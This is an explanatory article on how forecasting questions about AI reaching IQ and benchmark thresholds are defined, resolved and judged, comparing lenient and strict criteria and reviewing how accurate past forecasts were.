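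The contest's limits explain much of the gap. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), each entry that year had to attempt 100 tasks in under 12 hours on a single graphics chip with no internet access. A chatbot that runs on its developer's servers can't compete under those conditions. The 2025 contest also limited spending on computing, to $50 according to traders, and required winners to make their work open source. One trader pointed out that the market's title and description didn't seem to match, and only the discussion below them made clear that a commercial lab's score wouldn't count.

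In 2024 a team called MindsAI got the highest score in the contest, 55.5 percent, but the open-source rule kept it from winning a prize because it didn't publish its solution. The website Good Judgment Open wrote two questions about the 2025 contest, and a repeat of the MindsAI case would have counted in only one of them. *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2025) excludes any model that the organisers disqualify. *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) makes an exception for a team disqualified only because it wouldn't license its work.

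The second question also breaks ties in favour of the model with the lower cost per task. If the costs are equal, the organisation listed first among the possible answers wins, which is arbitrary but guarantees an answer. The first question resolved to the 20 to 30 percent range. The second resolved to "Another organization", although forecasters had given OpenAI the highest probability.

An official source can also change its rules. The creator of the Manifold market *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* promised to use only ARC Prize's verified leaderboard, but ARC Prize made its scoring rules more generous while the market was open. The creator chose the new rules because the data needed to apply the old ones wasn't public.

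GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on that benchmark with the adapter and 62.7 percent without it. Both scores exceed 50 percent, so the setup wouldn't affect how this market resolves, but it would if the cut-off were 80 percent.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* has two more rules that could affect an IQ question. It counts missing answers as wrong and lists only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. If GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 73 on the Mensa Norway quiz came from missing answers, a forecaster would need the first rule to know whether the score counts.

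### When people have to judge

Precise criteria can fail to capture what a question's author wants to know. An early forecasting tournament included a question on whether China would have a violent confrontation with a neighbour in the South China Sea. The author was interested in military aggression, but the criteria counted any fatal clash between people from different countries. The question resolved as yes when a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer.

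An alternative is a resolution council, a panel of experts who judge whatever the written rules can't specify in advance. A council could decide whether a private puzzle is too similar to a published one. This can keep the answer closer to what the question's author meant, but forecasters then have to predict the judges' decisions as well as the event.

Victor Li, who created the market on "weak AGI" by the end of 2025, would resolve it yes only if "industry experts" agreed that weak AGI existed. One trader compared this to asking a car salesman how good the car is. Another asked what would happen if nobody had run the required Turing test. Li replied that the market could still resolve yes if he and most experts believed the system qualified. He said he expected to see weak AGI himself but was betting no, in a market he would judge, because he doubted the experts would recognise it.

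Naming the judges in advance helps, since forecasters can study their views and ask them questions. Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, were the judges for Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Traders still disagreed about whether a new model could qualify by solving the problems from an earlier contest. One thought this was fair if the model hadn't seen the problems, because the market was about technical capability.

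A larger panel reduces some errors. If each of three judges has an 80 percent chance of being right and they make mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.90.

But the judges may all share the same mistaken view of what an IQ test measures, in which case a vote doesn't help. Experts also cost money and take time. It therefore makes sense to give a council a few narrow decisions and settle everything else in writing.

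### Two sets of criteria for the 90th-percentile question

The drafts below turn the question into a lenient contract and a strict one.

| | Lenient version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Any one language model that the public can use | The most capable public models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic; all three must pass |
| Tests | Any one cognitive ability test, even if its questions are public; no admissions, licensing or school exams | Every WAIS-5 index that a taker without hands can complete, and a new matrix test with at least 35 unpublished puzzles |
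| Norms | The test's own IQ scale for the general adult public | WAIS-5 norms for ages 25 to 29; for the matrix test, at least 500 adults matched to the US census |
| Format | Words or images | The format that people get |
| Time and tools | No time limit; any built-in tool except web search | The time limits that people get; no tools |
| Passing score | An average IQ of at least 120 over three or more complete sittings | On each index and the matrix test, an average of at least 127 over five sittings, with at least 120 in four of them |
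| Unanswered questions | The tester may repeat a question up to ten times after a refusal, then marks it wrong | Wrong |
| Deadline | Model released and tested by 31 December 2025 | Model released by 31 December 2025; testing of the same version may continue until 31 December 2026 |
| Source | A public report by any tester independent of the developer | Two licensed psychologists with no ties to the developers, who publish the scores, instructions and settings |
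| If nobody runs the tests | No | Ambiguous, unless a completed test already shows a failure |
| Disputes | The platform's administrators apply the text | A panel of three, named in advance, who may not forecast on the question |

Both versions use the end of 2025, so any difference between their answers comes from the standard and not the date. Anyone who reads "by 2025" strictly can make the release deadline a year earlier. The deadline is midnight UTC, which is also Metaculus's default time zone when a question doesn't specify one. Both versions require an IQ of at least 120, because tests report whole numbers and the 90th percentile is 119.2.

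The lenient version accepts one model and one test because the weakest reading of the question requires no more. It still requires three sittings, since a single pass wouldn't show that a model passes reliably. A model may use its built-in tools, since its users can, but not web search, which would let it look up the answers to a published quiz. The ten repeats match Tracking AI's procedure. An independent tester is enough because a public quiz costs little to give and is easy for others to repeat. For the same reason, it is reasonable to resolve the question as no if nobody reports a result. The main weakness is that a model could pass with memorised answers.

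The strict version names three developers in advance, so nobody can choose the models after seeing the scores. Each model has to pass every index because a high verbal score can hide a very low visual one. The Coding subtest doesn't count because it requires handwriting. The new matrix test guards against contamination, since examiners have used the WAIS for years and its questions may have leaked. The psychologists would have to give the puzzles through accounts whose data the developers have agreed not to keep or train on.

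The WAIS-5 norms are for ages 25 to 29, the group that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues chose for the 2024 models. For the matrix test, a larger norm group gives a more precise estimate of the 90th percentile. With n people in the group, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / n), which is 3 percentage points for 100 people and 1.3 for 500.

Images, time limits and a ban on tools keep the conditions close to those of the norm group. The average of 127 leaves room for measurement error. Requiring 120 in all five sittings would be harsher than most people in the top tenth could manage, so the strict version allows one lower score. A model with a 90 percent chance of reaching 120 at each sitting would do so at least four times out of five with probability

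0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.92,

while a model with a 50 percent chance would do so only 19 percent of the time.

Testing may continue for a year after the deadline because the question is about what the models of 2025 could do. The tests must use the version of each model that was available at the deadline, since developers often update a product without changing its name. If nobody pays for all the testing, even with the extra year, the strict version of the question resolves as Ambiguous, because an untested model hasn't failed. But one failed index is enough to resolve it as No, because all three models have to pass every index.

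The strict version's panel decides only whether any of the new puzzles is too close to a published one and whether the testers gave a model more help than the manual allows. It can't change the cut-off, the list of models or the deadline, so forecasters can rely on those from the day the question opens.

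## Forecasts of the threshold and how they came out

Maxim Lott of Tracking AI made the forecast closest to the 90th-percentile question. In March 2024, when the best model scored 101 on an IQ test, he extrapolated that Anthropic's Claude 4 would score about 120 within 12 to 16 months. Claude 4 was released within that period and scored about 120, but another company's model had already reached that score.

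### Three Claude models and a straight line

Lott's extrapolation used three scores on the verbalised Mensa Norway quiz: 64 for Claude 1, 82 for Claude 2 and 101 for Claude 3. The steps between them are 18 and 19 points, so one more average step gives

101 + (18 + 19) / 2 = 119.5.

Anthropic released Claude 1, 2 and 3 in March 2023, July 2023 and March 2024, about four and eight months apart. If the gap grew by another four months, Claude 4 would come after 12 months, and if it doubled again, after 16. Lott's range probably came from these two figures, which point to a release between March and July 2025.

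Three scores are very little to go on. Lott gave each model the quiz twice, according to *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), for a total of 70 answers. If each answer was independently right or wrong, luck would typically shift a model's average by five or six IQ points. Extending the line magnifies such errors. The best-fitting line through the three scores gives

Claude 4 = 4/3 × Claude 3 + 1/3 × Claude 2 − 2/3 × Claude 1 = 119.3,

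so six lucky points in Claude 3's score would add eight to the forecast. The standard error of the whole forecast is about nine points. One standard error either way runs from 110, the 75th percentile, to 128, the 97th. This is probably an overestimate, since models tend to repeat their answers, but it assumes that progress really follows a straight line.

The steps from Claude 1 to Claude 2 and from Claude 2 to Claude 3 were also more alike than Lott had reason to expect. Under the same assumption about luck, they would differ by 10 points or more about half the time. Claude 1's score is almost uninformative, because random guessing gives 63.5 and a much weaker model would have scored the same. Without that score, the only evidence for the trend is the step from Claude 2 to Claude 3.

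Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 (Epoch AI, *Claude Opus 4*), between 14 and 15 months after Claude 3. Opus 4 scored 118 on the quiz that June, just below the cut-off of 119. Voronoi listed the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at 127, and Electronics360 (2025) still listed that score in July. Lott's figure of about 120 fell between the two scores, but it held only for puzzles in words. Opus 4 scored 80 with images.

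Lott's forecast predicted too late a date for when any model would pass the threshold. OpenAI's o1 scored 120 in September 2024, six months after Lott's post, and o3 had reached 136 by the time Claude 4 came out. Lott had extrapolated from one company's releases, and none of his three data points was a reasoning model.

### What Metaculus users expected

The two Metaculus questions about IQ ask for a date. Each forecaster spreads probability over possible dates, and Metaculus combines the forecasts. The median is the date by which the combined forecast gives the event a 50 percent chance. Half the probability lies between the quartiles.

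| Question | Snapshot | Median | Quartiles | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98th percentile on a Mensa admission test | December 2024 | 3 December 2025 | October 2024 to October 2027 | 103 |
| 98th percentile on a Mensa admission test | July 2025 | 26 January 2026 | November 2024 to January 2028 | 105 |
| IQ above 130 on a test outside the training data | October 2025 | 2 April 2026 | December 2025 to October 2026 | 10 |
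| IQ above 130 on a test outside the training data | June 2026 | 30 August 2026 | May to December 2026 | 12 |

The first median on Metaculus moved 54 days later over seven months when models improved quickly. Forecasters may have concluded that o3's score of 136 in April 2025 didn't count because it came from a practice quiz, or they may not have looked at the question again. The question had only two more forecasters in July than in December.

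In the December 2024 snapshot, a quarter of the probability also fell before 11 October 2024, which had already passed. The question was still open, so attentive forecasters should have given little weight to past dates. Some of the forecasts were probably years old, so the median is a poor guide to what well-informed people believed at the time.

A model first reached the 98th percentile on the public quiz in April 2025 and on Lott's private test by July 2026. The forecast's median date, December 2025, was eight months too late for the public quiz and seven months too early for the private test. The choice of test changed the date by 15 months, more than the forecast's error on either test.

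The private test is the natural comparison for the 130 question. In October 2025, the Metaculus median was about three months before the date GPT-5.6 scored 136, and that date fell within the forecast's quartiles. By June 2026, the median had moved to the end of August, slightly after the actual date. Both forecasts were good, but with 10 or 12 participants they are close to the opinions of a few individuals.

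### A line that runs off the scale

Jaš had more data than Lott. For each of the two tests, he took the highest score on Tracking AI in each month from May 2024 to September 2025, fitted a straight line, and extended it by a year. The table compares four of his projections with the highest scores reported near the projected dates.

| Test | Projection | Highest reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Public quiz | 140 in November 2025 | 147 in December 2025 |
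| Public quiz | 160 in May 2026 | 150 in April 2026 |
| Private test | 120 in November 2025 | 125 in September 2025 |
| Private test | 140 in June 2026 | 136 in July 2026 |

The private projections were fairly accurate. The 147 that Analytics Vidhya reported for GPT-5.2 Pro was also not far from the public line, but the line soon left the range of possible scores. Thirteen right answers give an IQ of 85, so at about 2.9 points per question a perfect quiz is worth

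85 + 2.92 × (35 − 13) = 149,

which is almost exactly the 150 that CryptoSlate reported for GPT-5.4 Pro. A score of 160 would take 39 right answers, and the 170 that Jaš projected for September 2026 would take 42, on a quiz with 35 questions. A curve that flattened near full marks would have avoided this.

An IQ of 170 would also correspond to about one person in 650,000 on a bell curve. The WAIS-5 norm group has 2,020 people, so even a quiz with more questions could not realistically establish who belongs at that level.

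The public line was probably too steep as well. It rises from about 80 in May 2024 to 140 16 months later, or 3.75 points a month. But Claude 3 had scored 101 two months before the line starts, and measuring from that score gives a rise of 39 points in 18 months, or 2.2 a month. Using each month's highest score also favours lucky results, and this bias grows if the website tests more models over time.

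### The record on AI benchmarks

There are too few IQ forecasts to show whether forecasters tend to be too cautious, but forecasts of AI benchmark scores have a longer record. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters competed for prizes by predicting the best scores on four benchmarks as of June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which contains problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on subjects from school to postgraduate level. Computer science undergraduates had scored between 40 and 90 percent on MATH, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI.

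| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising deliberately distorted images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had not expected models to pass 50 percent on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt thought even that was fast (Steinhardt, *AI forecasting one year in*, 2022). He had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026. The 2022 result was already at the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

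The miss was large partly because of timing. The 50.3 percent came from Minerva, a Google model whose results appeared on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7 percent, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high for 2022. The forecasts for the following years would still have been wrong. One release can greatly change how accurate a forecast for a single date looks, and the same is true for a question that ends on 31 December.

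Some forecasters learned from the surprise. A year later the records were 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that these results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his own July 2022 forecasts. Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. At one point their median was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt had estimated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2 percent.

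In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also in 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI and other subjects. Some were experts in a field and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records. The table uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probability each group assigned to what later happened.

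| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were not cautious about all technology, as they were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount. Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that continued the current trend, so expert judgement had no proven advantage over crude methods like Lott's straight line.

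QuALITY is also the clearest case of a forecast that was too high. *QuALITY* (2021) defines its hard questions as those that most people got wrong when they had to answer quickly. When people had more time, the majority answer of three was right on 89.1 percent of these questions. The Metaculus question *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (elifland, 2022) asked for the best score by January 2025. The community forecast was 80.6 and the result was 69.7. SAT-style scoring deducts a third of a point for each wrong answer, so the human accuracy of 89.1 percent is a score of about 85, and forecasters had therefore expected models to come close to people.

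QuALITY scores were higher than forecast in the tournament but lower than forecast on Metaculus, which suggests that the two questions counted different results. Developers had little reason to run their best models on a three-year-old reading test, and unsubmitted scores don't count toward the record. The same problem affects forecasts of WAIS results, which also depend on whether anyone tests the best models and reports their scores.

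A nearly perfect forecast can also be misleading. The community forecast for *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025* (romeodean, 2024) was 87.6 percent, and the result was 87.7 percent. But OpenAI announced o3's score of 87.7 percent on 20 December 2024, and forecasters could update their predictions until 31 December, so they could look up the answer before the question closed.

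*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 questions that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, had commissioned. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The errors cancelled out when pooled, so a check for overall bias would have missed them.

### The forecasts for 2025

The best record for 2025, the year of the later deadline, is a survey by the website AI Digest in which 421 people forecast AI's progress by the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

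| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
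| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. They were much more accurate than the 2021 forecasts, although these forecasters were unusual. Most of them came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

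Some of the errors had little to do with the models' abilities. Many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because a model that wins security contests might attract scrutiny. The starting figure for revenue combined some numbers from August 2024 with later ones. Epoch AI calculates that threefold growth from a corrected start of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, still far below actual revenue. Even people who expected very fast progress underestimated revenue.

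None of the survey's questions was about IQ, but the results suggest that by the start of 2025 an informed forecaster could predict test scores a year ahead with moderate errors. That would have been accurate enough to predict that the best models would pass the cut-off on the public quiz, since they finished the year more than 20 points above it.

### The 90th percentile at work

Forecasts look very different when the 90th percentile refers to jobs. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would be able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires the system to be on sale and to beat that professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, judged by performance in 2025. The system may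 cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The event counts as having happened once more than half the panel agrees that it has.

The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the experts' median date is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. These dates leave out the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century. Including it, the experts' forecast implies

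0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent by 2050,

and reaches 50 percent only in about 2057. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from two separate questions.)

Language models had exceeded the 90th percentile on a matrix quiz more than a year before the survey. The panel's dates may be later largely because its question covers "every" occupation. An IQ question can resolve when one model passes one test, while the panel's question resolves only when AI reaches the standard in the last occupation. The same rate of progress could therefore justify an early date for one test and a late date for all jobs. Suppose there are 200 occupations, and the dates when AI reaches the standard in each follow a bell curve centered on 2035 with a standard deviation of four years. AI would reach the standard in the first around 2024 and in the last around 2046.

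The standard is also higher within each occupation, because models are compared with professionals who have done the work for years. Their tasks can last for weeks, involve other people and have no answer key. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench's research tasks give quick, clear feedback, unlike a real project with millions of lines of code. Developers can also train specifically for a popular benchmark, and the resulting gains may not carry over to a job.

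Broad ability is also harder to forecast because forecasters get so little feedback. Steinhardt could check his MATH forecast after a year and correct his reasoning, which nobody can do with a forecast for 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, but describes extending their methods to distant questions as an open problem. Accuracy on short-term questions may not even show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 results as those who expected them later.

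The panel's dates may be too late. The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Experts have underestimated progress in broader abilities too. Planned Obsolescence describes a mid-2022 survey in which machine learning researchers thought AI was years from writing a high-school history essay, which ChatGPT could do within months.

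But experts have sometimes overestimated AI progress, so not all the evidence points towards earlier dates. In a 2016 survey of the same kind, researchers expected faster progress in robotics and game playing than occurred. The robotics result matters less here because the panel's definition excludes physical work.

The panel's answers vary greatly by task. In an earlier round, superforecasters expected AI to beat a benchmark of forecasting questions by 2028 and experts by 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the published summary left out important nuance. Even so, those dates are about two decades earlier than those for all professional work, which includes forecasting.

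Metaculus users also expect general AI much sooner than the panel does. In June 2026, the median forecast from about 1,900 users was February 2033. The median for the weaker version, which includes the SAT condition, was June 2028. The panel and Metaculus define general AI differently, so the 17-year gap between 2033 and 2050 is not purely a disagreement about the speed of progress. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, and people who expect general AI soon may be more likely to answer this one.
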